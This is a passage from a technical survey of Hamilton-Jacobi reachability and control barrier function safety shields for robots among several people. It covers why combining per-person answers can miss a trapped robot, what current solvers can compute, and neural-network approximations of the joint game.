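The amount of computation then falls from $k^n$ to roughly $k^m$, where $m$ is the number of variables in the largest part. If failure in any one part counts as failure of the whole, as in the warehouse, the unsafe set is the union of the parts' unsafe sets.

Chen and Tomlin's main result covers systems that fail only when all parts are in the danger zone at once. Two quadrotors collide only if they overlap both east-west and north-south, and in a simple model the two directions have separate accelerations. The solver can therefore treat each direction as a separate game with two variables (relative position and relative velocity). It takes the larger of the two margins at each moment, then the smallest of these values over time. At 100 points per variable, this replaces one grid of 100 million points with two grids of 10,000 points each.

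In *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016), Chen, Herbert and colleagues extended the idea to parts that share some variables and a control. For instance, a car's eastward and northward positions both depend on its heading and turn rate. This let them handle a quadrotor model with ten variables. They warn that backward reachable tubes often do not split the way sets for a single moment do, and that disturbances can make the result slightly conservative.

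### Why people around one robot do not split

A robot among several people seems to have the same structure: the parts share the robot's state and control, and each person adds a separate piece. The difference lies in the failure set. Suppose for simplicity that two people walk along known paths. A collision is unavoidable if

$$\text{for every } u^R:\ (\text{the robot hits person 1 or person 2}).$$

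Checking each person separately finds only the states in which

$$(\text{for every } u^R \text{ it hits person 1})\ \text{ or }\ (\text{for every } u^R \text{ it hits person 2}).$$

If some of the robot's actions lead into one person and all the rest lead into the other person, the first condition holds because, when each person is checked separately, some action avoids that person. The second condition fails because no single action avoids both people.

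The same conflict appears in the Hamiltonian. In relative coordinates, the robot's turn rate $\omega_R$ enters every person's equations, because everyone's relative position changes when the robot turns. With $p^i_1, p^i_2, p^i_3$ as the gradient components for person $i$ and $\bar\omega$ as the limit on the turn rate, the robot's best turn contributes

$$\bar\omega\,\Big|\sum_{i} \big(p^i_1x^i_2 - p^i_2x^i_1 - p^i_3\big)\Big|.$$

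If the robot could choose a separate turn for each person, the absolute value would go inside the sum. Suppose the bracket is $+2$ for someone the robot should avoid by turning left and $-2$ for someone it should avoid by turning right. Separate turns would contribute $4\bar\omega$, but the robot can make only one turn, so the brackets cancel and turning contributes nothing.

Festa and Vinter (2014), in *Decomposition of Differential Games*, worked out when separate solutions are exact even though the parts share a control. In their pursuit games, the value $u$ is the time until the first contact, which the pursuers try to shorten and the evader tries to lengthen. With $u_j$ as the value against pursuer $j$ alone, they ask when

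$$u(x) = \min_j\, u_j(x).$$

The right-hand side is the *lower envelope* of the smaller games. Where one pursuer is clearly the most dangerous, the envelope equals that pursuer's $u_j$ and satisfies the equation automatically. Where two or more tie, the envelope has a crease and must pass an extra test. If the game's equation is $F(x,u,\nabla u)=0$, then every weighted average of the tied gradients must satisfy

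$$F\Big(x,\,u,\,\sum_j \lambda_j \nabla u_j\Big) \le 0, \qquad \lambda_j \ge 0,\quad \sum_j\lambda_j = 1.$$

An evader with no choices, such as a robot committed to a fixed path, always passes the test. All that matters is which pursuer can reach it first, so it is enough to check each one alone. Checking the people together can be necessary only if the robot can react to them. The test also succeeds in one of Festa and Vinter's examples, in which several pursuers chase an evader along a line from behind, because accelerating away at full power is the evader's best reply to all of them.

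It fails when the pursuers are on both sides. Festa and Vinter set the pursuers' top speed to 1 and the evader's to $\alpha < 1$, which gives

$$F = |p_2| + |p_3| - \alpha|p_1| - 1,$$

where $p_1$ is the slope of the value in the evader's position, and $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the slopes in the pursuers' positions. If both pursuers are equally far away, the two values of $p_1$ are $-1/(1-\alpha)$ and $+1/(1-\alpha)$. They cancel in the average, the term for the evader's escape disappears, and $F$ comes to $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, which is greater than zero.

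The difference is large in a corridor. Suppose a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s stands between two people, each 6 metres away and able to walk at 1.5 m/s. It can avoid either person alone for 12 seconds by retreating, but if both approach, it has only 4 seconds. A shield that checks each person separately over a 10-second horizon would classify the robot as safe, even though the two together could reach it within that time. A robot that could outrun either person would also be trapped between them.

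Festa and Vinter's solution also shows that, at these speeds, if one person is at least five times as far away as the other, the nearer one catches the robot before the farther one can affect the outcome. Solving for each person separately then gives the exact answer, even though the two are on opposite sides of the robot.

*Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026) gives an exact way to split a task with several goals into a series of simpler games. When there is an opponent, the method requires that postponing the switch to the later part of the task never make the whole task easier, a condition the one-player version does not need. Each simpler game still has the full joint state, so the method does not reduce the computation added by each extra person.

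### What current solvers can reach

In 2015, Chen and Tomlin described problems with about five variables as intractable. In *Multi-Agent Reach-Avoid Games* (2023), Hu, Bui and Chen solved a joint game with six variables. One defender tries to stop two attackers from reaching a target, and each player has two position variables. They used the *OptimizedDP* library, which can handle up to seven variables, and considered games with more than three players intractable even with this simple model. The limit rose by about two variables in eight years, enough to add one person in the simplest model.

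For larger games, Hu, Bui and Chen use an optimisation program that assigns at most two attackers to each defender. The program uses two lists for each defender, one of individual attackers that can beat that defender and one of pairs that can beat it together. Both lists are necessary because a defender that can stop either of two attackers may be unable to stop both.

A robot that recalculates its table while driving must use fewer variables. Weekly and Bayen's solver, from November 2026, handles at most four. They tested it on the workstation graphics card (an Nvidia RTX 4000 Ada) and on a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer small enough to fit inside a robot. The Jetson took about three times as long as the workstation card, needing 29 milliseconds for three variables with 51 points each and 54 milliseconds for four variables with 31 points each. These speeds require 32-bit numbers, since 64-bit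 arithmetic is 21 to 33 times slower on the workstation card. In the four-variable problems, the lower precision changed the classification of up to 0.1 percent of grid cells, so they advise treating a thin band around the edge of the unsafe set as uncertain.

In the simplest model, four variables can describe one robot and two people. With 31 points per variable over an area 20 metres across, the points would be 67 centimetres apart. A third person would multiply the number of points by $31^2$, or 961. At the same speed per point, the calculation would take about 16 seconds on the workstation card instead of 16 milliseconds, which is far too slow for a shield that has to respond to people walking nearby.

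Weekly and Bayen also report a multi-agent calculation whose computing time does not depend on the number of agents. For six firefighting drones, the calculation takes about 16 milliseconds to find which drone can reach each place first, compared with roughly 70 milliseconds for six separate calculations. But the lower envelope is exact here because the drones cooperate, have identical dynamics and face no opponent, conditions that people around a robot don't meet.

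Faster hardware lets the robot solve a game on a finer grid, but the improvement shrinks as variables are added. Halving the grid spacing in $n$ variables multiplies the number of points by $2^n$ and doubles the number of time steps. A computer that is 16 times faster can double the resolution of a three-variable game, but it improves the resolution of a six-variable game by a factor of only about 1.5.

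Adding a person at the same resolution requires 10,000 times the computing capacity in the simplest model and a million times in the three-variable model. If speed and memory both doubled every two years, computers would need about 27 years to accommodate each extra person in the first model and 40 in the second. Weekly and Bayen say of their own solver that "we only move the constants", meaning that it changes the amount of computation by a constant factor but not how fast it grows.

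Methods without a grid can handle far more variables but lose the guarantee that comes with a converged grid solution. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) uses random sampling for a game with 14 pursuers, one evader and 45 variables. A grid with 101 points per variable would need about $10^{90}$ cells, while the sampling method uses 7.2 MB of memory per iteration. There is no grid solution to check the answer against, and *HJ-Gauss* presents its results as evidence of scalability, "not certified accuracy". Neural networks have the same difficulty. *ConDR*, for example, has no reference solution for its nine-variable problem with three vehicles.

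The other way to keep the tables small is to replace the joint game with separate games between pairs. *Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance* (2026) suggests doing this for nearby pairs in large groups of satellites, so that the computation grows with the number of pairs instead of exponentially with the number of satellites.

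## Can the robot deal with each person separately and combine the answers?

Solving a separate game for each person avoids the enormous tables of the joint game, because the same small table can be used for every person. But the combined answers don't prove that the robot is safe, because it may be able to avoid each person individually and still have no way to avoid them all at once.

### Two people in a corridor

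A robot stands in a narrow corridor, midway between two people. It can move at 1 m/s in either direction and reverse instantly, and the people walk at up to 0.8 m/s. Each person's centre is 3 metres from the robot's, and contact occurs at 0.6 metres, which leaves 2.4 metres of free space on either side. The robot is faster than both people, so it could back away from either one alone indefinitely and keep all 2.4 metres.

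The free space on the robot's two sides totals 4.8 metres at the start. If both people walk towards the robot, this total shrinks by 1.6 metres per second wherever the robot goes, so none is left after 3 seconds. Driving towards one person only makes the contact happen sooner. But at the start, a shield with one value function per person computes a margin of 2.4 metres for each and does not intervene.

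In an open hall, the same two people could not trap the robot. It could leave at right angles to the line between them and keep at least 1.2 metres of free space, even if both tried to cut it off. With three people evenly spaced around it at the same distance, one of them could cut it off whichever straight line it took.

### Inevitable collision states

A state from which every possible course of action leads to a collision is an *inevitable collision state*, a concept that Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama introduced. Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard (2008), in *An Efficient and Generic 2D Inevitable Collision State-Checker*, show how to find such states when several objects are moving. They write $\text{ICS}(B_i, \tilde u)$ for the states from which the robot hits object $B_i$ if it carries out the manoeuvre $\tilde u$. The complete set is then

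$$\text{ICS}(\mathcal{B}) = \bigcap_{\tilde u}\ \bigcup_{i}\ \text{ICS}(B_i, \tilde u).$$

For each manoeuvre, the union is the set of states from which the robot hits at least one object. The intersection of these sets contains the states from which the robot hits at least one object whichever manoeuvre it chooses.

The table applies this to the corridor when both people walk towards the robot at full speed. Each column considers one person alone.

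| Robot's manoeuvre | Person on the left | Person on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Drive left at 1 m/s | Contact after 1.3 s | No contact |
| Stand still | Contact after 3 s | Contact after 3 s |
| Drive right at 1 m/s | No contact | Contact after 1.3 s |

The formula works along the rows. Every row contains a contact, and the same is true of every other way the robot could move, so a collision is inevitable. A pairwise method works down the columns. It looks for a person whom no manoeuvre avoids, finds none and accepts the state. In symbols, it has swapped the two operations:

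$$\bigcup_{i}\ \bigcap_{\tilde u}\ \text{ICS}(B_i, \tilde u)\ \subseteq\ \text{ICS}(\mathcal{B}).$$

The set on the left contains only unsafe states, but it leaves out the states in which different people block different manoeuvres. A shield that uses this set will let the robot drive into those states.

A computer can test only some of a robot's infinitely many manoeuvres. Testing fewer enlarges the intersection, the set of states the robot treats as unsafe, so the robot may reject some safe states but will not accept an unsafe one. Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard's algorithm tests a fixed set of braking manoeuvres and one "imitating" manoeuvre per object, in which the robot matches that object's velocity. The number of checks grows roughly with the square of the number of objects, far more slowly than the exponential growth of the joint game.

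This algorithm requires a prediction of how the objects will move. The car example assumes that each object keeps a constant velocity, so the result is no longer valid if a pedestrian turns. Althoff, Brand and colleagues (2011) point out in *Computing unions of inevitable collision states and increasing safety to unexpected obstacles* that the calculation also cannot be split by obstacle, so the robot normally has to redo it when another object appears. They developed a modified calculation that adds obstacles one after another.

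### The minimum of the pairwise values

Value functions have the same problem. If $V_i$ is the value of the game against person $i$ alone and $V$ is the value of the joint game, then

$$V(x) \le \min_i V_i(x^R, x^i).$$

This is because an opponent who controls everyone can chase the robot with person $i$ alone and bring that person as close as in the two-player game. The closest person is never farther away than person $i$, so $V$ cannot exceed $V_i$ for any $i$.

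The minimum of the pairwise values is therefore only an upper bound on the true margin. A negative minimum means the robot is unsafe, but a positive one doesn't guarantee that it is safe. In the corridor, the minimum is 2.4 metres, while the joint value is at most zero. Chen and colleagues showed how to rebuild the unsafe set of a car or quadrotor from smaller parts, but they left the case of several failure sets joined by "or", which arises when several people are around a robot, outside the scope of their paper.

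### Giving each vehicle one duty

Pairwise solutions are more useful when the vehicles cooperate. *Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming* (Chen, Shih and Tomlin, 2016) uses two properties of the two-player game. A vehicle that takes its best evasive action avoids the other vehicle whatever that vehicle does, so only one vehicle in each pair has to act. But a vehicle can take only one evasive action at a time, so it can be sure of avoiding only one other vehicle.

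A small optimisation program assigns the duties. The variable $\hat u_{ij}$ is 1 if vehicle $i$ must avoid vehicle $j$ and 0 otherwise, and the program solves

$$\max_{\hat u}\ \sum_{i \ne j} c_{ij}\,\hat u_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat u_{ij} + \hat u_{ji} \le 1, \quad \sum_j \hat u_{ij} \le 1, \quad \hat u_{ij} \in \{0,1\}.$$

The first constraint prevents two vehicles from both avoiding each other, which would waste one vehicle's effort, and the second has each vehicle avoid at most one other. The reward $c_{ij}$ is $-1$ while the pairwise value $V_{ij}$ is above a threshold, and becomes positive when $V_{ij}$ falls to it.

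When three vehicles are all in conflict, the rewards are 36 if vehicle 1 avoids vehicle 2, 25 if vehicle 2 avoids vehicle 3, and 16 if vehicle 3 avoids vehicle 1. The reverse duties earn only 4, 1 and 9, respectively. The program therefore assigns the first three duties, which form a circle. Any assignment in which vehicle 1 does not avoid vehicle 2 earns at most 34 in total, less than the 36 for that duty alone.

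These uneven rewards keep the vehicles from swapping duties midway. While vehicle 1 avoids vehicle 2, $V_{12}$ stays positive, but $V_{21}$ can become negative because vehicle 2 is doing something else. Once it does, only vehicle 1 can guarantee that the two stay apart. With the duties fixed, Chen and colleagues prove that if $V_{12}$, $V_{23}$ and $V_{31}$ start non-negative, they stay non-negative.

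The method's guarantee covers at most three vehicles because each vehicle can take on only one duty. Three vehicles form three pairs, so three duties are enough, but four vehicles form six pairs and can take on only four duties. For larger groups, the program still assigns duties sensibly, but without a guarantee.

Chen and colleagues simulated groups of three to eight vehicles, with 200 random starts for each group size, to compare the program with a simpler rule under which each vehicle avoids the other vehicle with the lowest pairwise value. The program produced no violations with three vehicles and also did better than the simpler rule in larger groups. In one example of the simpler rule, two vehicles avoided each other while the third came closer. The pairs then kept changing until the vehicles entered each other's danger zones.

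A robot cannot assign collision-avoidance duties to pedestrians. It doesn't need to prevent collisions between them, but $N$ people still form $N$ pairs with the robot. Only the robot is certain to do its part in each pair, and each duty it takes on covers only one person.

Other extensions rely even more on cooperation. Shih and El Ghaoui (2021), in *Reachability-based Safe Planning for Multi-Vehicle Systems with Multiple Targets*, guarantee safety for any number of vehicles by dividing them into a few teams. Members of a team start with the same heading and speed and apply identical controls, so the distances between them never change and the team can act as one large vehicle. Shih and El Ghaoui also describe an earlier method for four vehicles, in which a vehicle leaves the area if the conflict has no solution.

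### When the constraints for several people conflict

Many shields restrict the robot before the value reaches zero. They use a *control barrier function* $h$, which is positive at safe states and can be the value function itself, and they limit how fast it may fall:

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h.$$

The designer chooses the positive number $\gamma$. The condition lets $h$ fall quickly when $h$ is large, but the permitted rate shrinks towards zero as $h$ does. The shield therefore intervenes more gently than one that switches to full braking at the last moment. For most robot models the condition is linear in the robot's control $u$, so each person $i$ adds one inequality of the form $c_i + d_i \cdot u \ge 0$. The shield then selects the control closest to the ordinary controller's output that satisfies all the inequalities.

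Sometimes no such control exists. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) calls a set of constraints *compatible* at a state if at least one control satisfies them all. Without limits on the control, this is the case if and only if, for all weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$,

$$\sum_i \lambda_i d_i = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \sum_i \lambda_i c_i \ge 0.$$

The vectors $d_i$ are the directions in which the people push the robot's control. If some weighting makes these vectors cancel out, the people are pushing in opposing directions, and the constants $c_i$ must leave room for a control that satisfies every constraint. Limits on speed or acceleration are further constraints.

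In the corridor, let $u$ be the robot's speed to the right, and let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the free space to its left and right. If both people may approach at 0.8 m/s, the two constraints are

$$u \ge 0.8 - \gamma h_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad u \le \gamma h_2 - 0.8.$$

A common solution exists only if $h_1 + h_2 \ge 1.6/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$ per second, the robot needs at least 1.6 metres of free space in total. It starts with 4.8 metres and loses 1.6 metres every second, so the shield can find a permitted control for only the first two seconds. Contact follows one second later. It was already unavoidable at the start, even though the constraints were still compatible then.

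With more people, checking every pair of constraints is not enough, even for a single moment. A robot with two controls, such as speed and turn rate, may be able to satisfy the constraints for any two of three people but not for all three at once. Helly's theorem shows that if every three constraints have a common solution within this robot's control limits, all of them do.

*Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) studies when a robot with limited controls can satisfy all its constraints together. One of its proofs requires the constraint directions to be no more than 90 degrees apart, a condition that fails when people are on opposite sides of the robot.

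When no solution exists, designers often let the solver violate the constraints at a penalty. The robot then always receives a command, but the command is no longer proven safe.

### One barrier for a crowd

Derajić combines all the people into a single constraint. The method, which *CN-CBF* (2026) also describes, starts with a game between the robot and one pedestrian. For a ground robot this game has four variables (two for relative position, plus relative heading and the pedestrian's speed), and a graphics card solves it in about ten seconds. A neural network with 4,837 parameters then learns the solution in five and a half minutes. While driving, the robot runs this network for every pedestrian in view and combines the values $s_1, \dots, s_m$ with a smooth version of the minimum:

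$$s_{\text{all}} = -\frac{\ln\big(e^{-\beta s_1} + e^{-\beta s_2} + \dots + e^{-\beta s_m}\big)}{\beta}.$$

The result is never above the true minimum and at most $(\ln m)/\beta$ below it. Derajić's ground robot uses $\beta = 4$, so fifteen equally threatening pedestrians would reduce the margin by 0.68 metres, and two by 0.17 metres.

Even a distant pedestrian who comes into view lowers the combined value a little, which matters if the robot is already near the edge of the safe set. If the combined value is 0.1 metres, the new pedestrian must have a pairwise value of at least 0.28 metres. Otherwise the new combined value is negative and the shield can no longer certify the state.

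Combining the values for each person into a single constraint prevents conflicts between constraints, but it does not free a trapped robot. The gradient of the combined value is a weighted average of the gradients for the individual people. When the robot is midway between two people in the corridor, the parts that depend on its movement cancel, so its choice of direction has no immediate effect on the combined value.

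The method computes the value as the distance to the pedestrian minus a correction that cannot be negative, so however badly the network has learned, it never classifies a state as safe when the robot is already touching someone. This does not guarantee that the robot can remain in the states that the network classifies as safe. Derajić notes that the smooth minimum is cautious compared with the pairwise safe sets, but that those sets can be too optimistic about a group.

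In simulations, a ground robot with a top speed of 1 m/s crossed an area full of pedestrians who did not try to avoid it. The robot had a minimum speed of 0.25 m/s, so it could not stop, and it detected people only within 3.3 metres. It reached its goal without a collision in about 95 percent of 100 runs with 5 pedestrians, 92 percent with 10 and 82 percent with 15. With 15 pedestrians, the best of the four planners that Derajić tested for comparison had a success rate of 64 percent. Paths and travel times were similar, so the shield did not avoid collisions by taking long detours.

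One of those four planners used a network trained on joint value functions, which in principle account for trapping. Preparation took about 35 hours, including calculating 40,000 scenes, yet the planner still failed more often than the composite barrier at every crowd size. Derajić suggests that the scenes covered too few of the possible arrangements of people, and that the planner's slower reactions and limited horizon also contributed. The experiment does not separate these effects, but it does show that an approximate solution to the joint game can perform worse in practice than a good solution to the pairwise one.

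Derajić gives three possible reasons for the failures in dense crowds. Several pedestrians together may have blocked every escape route, even though the robot could have avoided any one of them alone. Some pedestrians turned more sharply than the model's limit of 0.35 radians per second, and others may have come into view too late. It is unknown how many failures each of these caused.

A simulated quadrotor with the same type of shield avoided collisions in every run with 5 pedestrians and in about 91 percent of runs with 20. Two standard barrier methods that use a separate constraint for each pedestrian fell to 76 and 79 percent with 20. Since these methods also used less accurate safe sets, the comparison doesn't show how much the shield's single constraint contributed.

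### Keeping all but one neighbour at a distance

Another approach is to prevent situations where constraints conflict. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three air taxis that turn slowly and cannot stop in mid-air. Every pair starts in its pairwise safe set, and all three aircraft try to avoid each other, but they still come closer than the required distance. Their starting state is what researchers call a *leaky corner*, a state that lies in every pairwise safe set but outside the joint safe set.

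Choi and colleagues calculate two value functions for each pair. One assumes both aircraft cooperate, and the other assumes the neighbour acts in the worst possible way. They prove that an aircraft can stay clear of all its neighbours if every pair is safe with cooperation and at most one neighbour is close enough to force a violation. The aircraft cooperates with that neighbour, while each of the others keeps its distance without the aircraft's help.

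They use the second value function to derive a *conflict range*, the distance beyond which a neighbour cannot force a violation. This range is 1 metre for small quadrotors that must stay 0.5 metres apart and about 1.4 kilometres for air taxis that must stay 670 metres apart.

The proof is written from one aircraft's point of view, and its neighbours' evasive manoeuvres can still interfere with each other. Choi and colleagues therefore rely on training for what the proof doesn't cover. They train a neural network to steer the aircraft and penalise it when more than one neighbour comes within the conflict range. A safety filter then corrects the network's commands with respect to the most urgent neighbour.

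With eight simulated quadrotors, the method produced no near-collisions, while a standard barrier method had them in 8.8 percent of the recorded data. The results for air taxis were less clear. When eight of them merged into one corridor, training with the penalty cut the rate of near-collisions from 0.042 to 0.021 percent and the average travel time from 618 to 451 seconds. But when 16 taxis used two crossing corridors, the rate was 0.056 percent, almost the same as the 0.058 percent for a network trained without any safety measures.

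A robot among people could use the conflict range as a warning that it is about to have to deal with two people at once. The proof would not apply, because it requires the other agents to stay out of this range, and pedestrians may walk into it.

### Searching for a path among several people

A pairwise table can also guide a path planner. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework* (Hu, Siu and Chen, 2026) describes a planner that builds paths from short segments. For each state the robot might visit, the planner looks up the pairwise value for each person in view and discards the state if any one of them makes it unsafe. The same table is used for everyone, so each extra person adds one lookup per state. The table takes up 23.9 MB and took about five minutes to compute.

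Hu and colleagues tested the planner on a real robot that patrolled a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. They compared three rules for discarding states, with the following times for three rounds of the patrol:

| States the planner discards | One person | Two people | Collisions with one / two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that overlap a person's present position | 111.5 s | 134.9 s | 1 / 3 |
| Those with a negative pairwise value | 118.2 s | 171.3 s | 0 / 0 |
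| Those where the pairwise value falls too fast | 157.6 s | 264.3 s | 0 / 0 |

The second person added 21 percent to the patrol time under the simplest rule, 45 percent when the planner used the pairwise value, and 68 percent under the strictest rule. These figures come from a few rounds in one room, but they suggest that a pairwise method can become much more cautious with each added person even though the amount of computation hardly grows.

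The lack of collisions in these tests does not show that the pairwise table is sufficient for two people. People walked around the robot when it stood still, so it could always end a dangerous encounter by stopping, and two people who behave this way cannot trap it. The planner also compares the robot's future states with the people's present positions, so the table must account for all their later movement.

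### Repairs that keep the proof

Smooth minimums, priority for the most urgent neighbour and penalties for violated constraints can all reduce collisions. None of them restores the proof, because the shield can still accept states from which the people can trap the robot, and a repair has to exclude those states.

One way is to test complete manoeuvres against everybody at once, in the order that the formula for inevitable collision states requires. If the robot always has one manoeuvre in reserve that avoids every movement the people might make, it does not matter whether they act separately or together. The number of checks per manoeuvre grows in proportion to the number of people. No such manoeuvre exists in the corridor, so the designer would have to accept a weaker guarantee, such as passive safety.

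A designer can also prove in advance that the constraints will never conflict. *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (2022) proposes an algorithm that proves or disproves this for a given set of barriers. To cover a robot among several people, the check has to include every combination of their positions, so each person adds variables, as in the joint game. If the check fails, the designer has to find a smaller safe set, and in the corridor none exists while both people may keep walking.

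The remaining option is to limit how many people can affect the robot at the same time. If a warehouse lets only one person at a time into each aisle, and the robot stays in its aisle while someone is there, the table for one person gives a complete proof. If two people may enter, the proof needs the joint table for two. Either proof depends on the warehouse enforcing the limit, for example with a gate that stops the robot when an extra person comes in.

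## Can a neural network solve the joint game and still give a proof?

A neural network can approximate the value function of the joint game without storing a grid. The joint table for a robot and two people with three variables each has $10^{12}$ entries, while DeepReach, a 2020 method that much of the later work builds on, uses a network with fewer than a million adjustable numbers. But the network's answer is only approximate, so a state it classifies as safe may be unsafe. Engineers can test the network after training, but the work needed to cover every possible state grows exponentially with the number of people.

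### Training a network on the equation

Bansal and Tomlin designed DeepReach to learn from the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation itself, so it needs no solved examples. The network takes a state and a time and returns a number $V_\theta(x,t)$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. At each training step, the computer draws 65,000 random states, calculates $V_\theta$ and its slopes there, and inserts them into the equation. The amount by which the left-hand side differs from zero is the *residual*. The computer then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average of

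$$\big|V_\theta(x,T)-\ell(x)\big| \;+\; \lambda\,\Big|\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial t}+H(x,t),\ \ \ell(x)-V_\theta(x,t)\Big\}\Big|,$$

where the first term applies only at the final time $T$ and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The first term is necessary because a constant function with a low enough value also satisfies the equation. Training begins at time $T$, where the answer is simply $\ell$, and gradually moves to earlier times.

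The network uses sine functions internally because the equation depends on the slopes of $V_\theta$ as well as its values. With more common functions, the errors were about ten times larger. In the two-vehicle game with three variables, DeepReach misclassified about 0.43 percent of states by volume.

Training took about 16 hours for a three-variable game, 17 hours for the same game in six variables, and 20 hours for a nine-variable game with a third vehicle. The times are similar because each training step samples the same number of states, but those states cover a larger game much more thinly. Over 100,000 steps, training samples 6.5 billion states. Arranged as a grid, they would give almost 1,900 points per variable in the three-variable game but only 12 in the nine-variable game.

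### What the joint solution found with three vehicles

The nine-variable game has two cooperating evaders and one pursuer, and the pursuer wins if any two of the three vehicles collide. For one arrangement of the evaders, Bansal and Tomlin mapped the pursuer positions that the network classifies as unsafe. The map contained the positions that the pairwise solutions mark as unsafe, plus an additional region. When the pursuer started in that region in a simulation, it forced the two evaders into each other. The evaders narrowly avoided a collision when the pursuer started just outside it.

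The network had therefore found a danger that involves all three vehicles, but without a grid solution for comparison, the experiment doesn't show how accurate the additional region is. The evaders' controls also came from the same network, so their failure to escape does not prove that escape was impossible.

Bansal and Tomlin repeated the simulation with the pairwise solutions, and no collision occurred. They take this as further evidence that the danger comes from the three-way interaction. That conclusion holds only if the pursuer also used the pairwise solutions and so missed a collision it could have forced. If the pursuer played optimally and the evaders still escaped, it could not have forced one.

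The roles are also the reverse of those in a crowd. A robot between two people is a single evader with two pursuers.

### Learning from simulated encounters

The second route is adversarial reinforcement learning, in which a robot and an opponent both learn by trial and error in a simulator. ISAACS, which Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac introduced in 2023, is a prominent example. It trains a value function together with a policy for each side. With the discounting that Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, describe, the value function should satisfy

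$$V(x,k)=\min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \gamma\,\max_{u^R}\min_{u^H}V(x',k+1)\Big\},$$

where $k$ counts the time steps, $x'$ is the next state and the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Each update then brings any two candidate value functions closer together by at least the factor $\gamma$, so repeated updates settle on a single answer.

Discounting makes dangers far in the future harder to detect. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps per second, a half-metre margin 20 seconds ahead is discounted to 7 centimetres, and a collision half a metre deep to minus 7 centimetres. A small network error can then make a collision look safe, or the reverse.

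This approach works with any simulator and doesn't need the slopes of $V$. Its main weakness, according to Feng and colleagues, is that the value function and both policies change at the same time, so each learns from the errors of the others. They tested ISAACS on a quadrotor with 13 variables that had to fly through a gate. After six hours of training, the value function classified 68 percent of states as safe, but the policy did not succeed from any of the states they sampled. However, Feng and colleagues developed a competing method, and their task had no opponent, while ISAACS was designed for tasks that have one.

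Their own method learns the policies more directly. For each control, the computer tries the highest and lowest settings and compares the values of the resulting states. A policy network then learns to imitate the better choices. Training moves backwards through time in short windows. At the end of each window, the computer corrects the value function against simulated encounters and freezes it, so the next window starts from fixed values. Each control requires two evaluations per state, so a person who only steers adds two.

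### Games with several agents

Feng and colleagues' largest game with opponents has ten variables and the same structure as a robot between two people. One evader and two pursuers move for eight seconds on a 10-by-10-unit field with a round obstacle in the middle. The pursuers drive at a constant speed, while the evader can brake or reach twice that speed. The pursuers win if one of them comes within 0.75 units of the evader or if the evader crashes, but the pursuers must avoid the obstacle and each other.

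No reference solution exists, so the measure of quality is how often the pursuers win. The baseline is a standard planner called MPPI, which simulates many possible control sequences and favours the best ones. The pursuers won in the following shares of trials:

| | MPPI evader | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|
| MPPI pursuers | 36% | 0% |
| Learned pursuers | 88% | 42% |

The learned policies were better on both sides, but the MPPI pursuers were weak opponents because each chased the evader independently. The 0 percent comes from only 50 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6 percent. The table also doesn't show how many unsafe states the value function classifies as safe, which matters most for a shield.

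Feng and colleagues do not give a training time for this game, but training on another ten-variable problem, in which two cooperating cars pass a stranded vehicle, took about an hour. The resulting policy succeeded in 99.7 percent of runs. A version of DeepReach took five hours to train and succeeded in 2.5 percent, and a reinforcement-learning method took six hours and succeeded in 3.5 percent. Feng and colleagues attribute their shorter training time mainly to faster software.

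A neural network can be more reliable than a grid even in a game small enough to solve with both. In one such game, with one robot, one person and four variables, the network wrongly predicted safety in 206 of 20,000 simulated encounters, compared with 1,569 for the grid solution. The grid had numerical errors where the value function changed sharply.

Predictive control can also improve the training. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) simulate many control sequences from a sampled state, keep the best and record its smallest margin. The network learns from these margins as well as from the equation. Their problems have up to 40 variables but no opponent, so the robot can achieve each recorded margin, apart from simulation error, and the margin cannot exceed the true value. An opponent in the problem removes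 this guarantee, because the margin looks larger than it is if the simulated opponent plays weakly.

*MADR* (2025) extends the idea to games by choosing the opponent's actions from the current value function. Its test has one evader, one pursuer and six variables, with a horizon of three seconds. The learned solution came within 0.03 percent of the grid solution, and its policies caught or escaped opponents more reliably than those of DeepReach and ISAACS. The test shows that the method can handle one opponent but leaves open whether it can handle two.

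The largest tests use networks of agents in which one "publisher" influences many "subscribers". Feng and colleagues' gradient-free method wrongly predicted success in 2.3 percent of cases with 40 variables and 2.1 percent with 80, about the same as DeepReach with predictive control. These problems split into small parts, so there is an exact solution to compare with. The problem of a robot among people does not split this way, so the tests are weak evidence for how well the method would work in crowds.

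*Solving nonconvex Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equations with PINN-based policy iteration* (Yang, Gim and Kim, 2026) uses publisher-subscriber games with opponents and random noise. The method fixes both sides' policies, solves the simpler equation that results, improves the policies and repeats. The paper proves that the exact version of this method converges, but only if noise affects every variable and each side's best action changes smoothly. The bang-bang actions of a collision game violate the second condition.

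### When an approximation is still a proof

An approximate value function can prove safety if all its errors are on the cautious side. It then has to satisfy two inequalities at every state and time:

$$V_\theta \le \ell \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial t}+H \ge 0.$$

Suppose $V_\theta$ is positive at the start. The second inequality guarantees that the robot always has an action that keeps $V_\theta$ from falling, whatever the people do. The first ensures that the actual margin $\ell$ is at least as large as $V_\theta$, so $\ell$ stays positive and no collision occurs. The argument works for any smooth function that satisfies both inequalities, however the designer found it.

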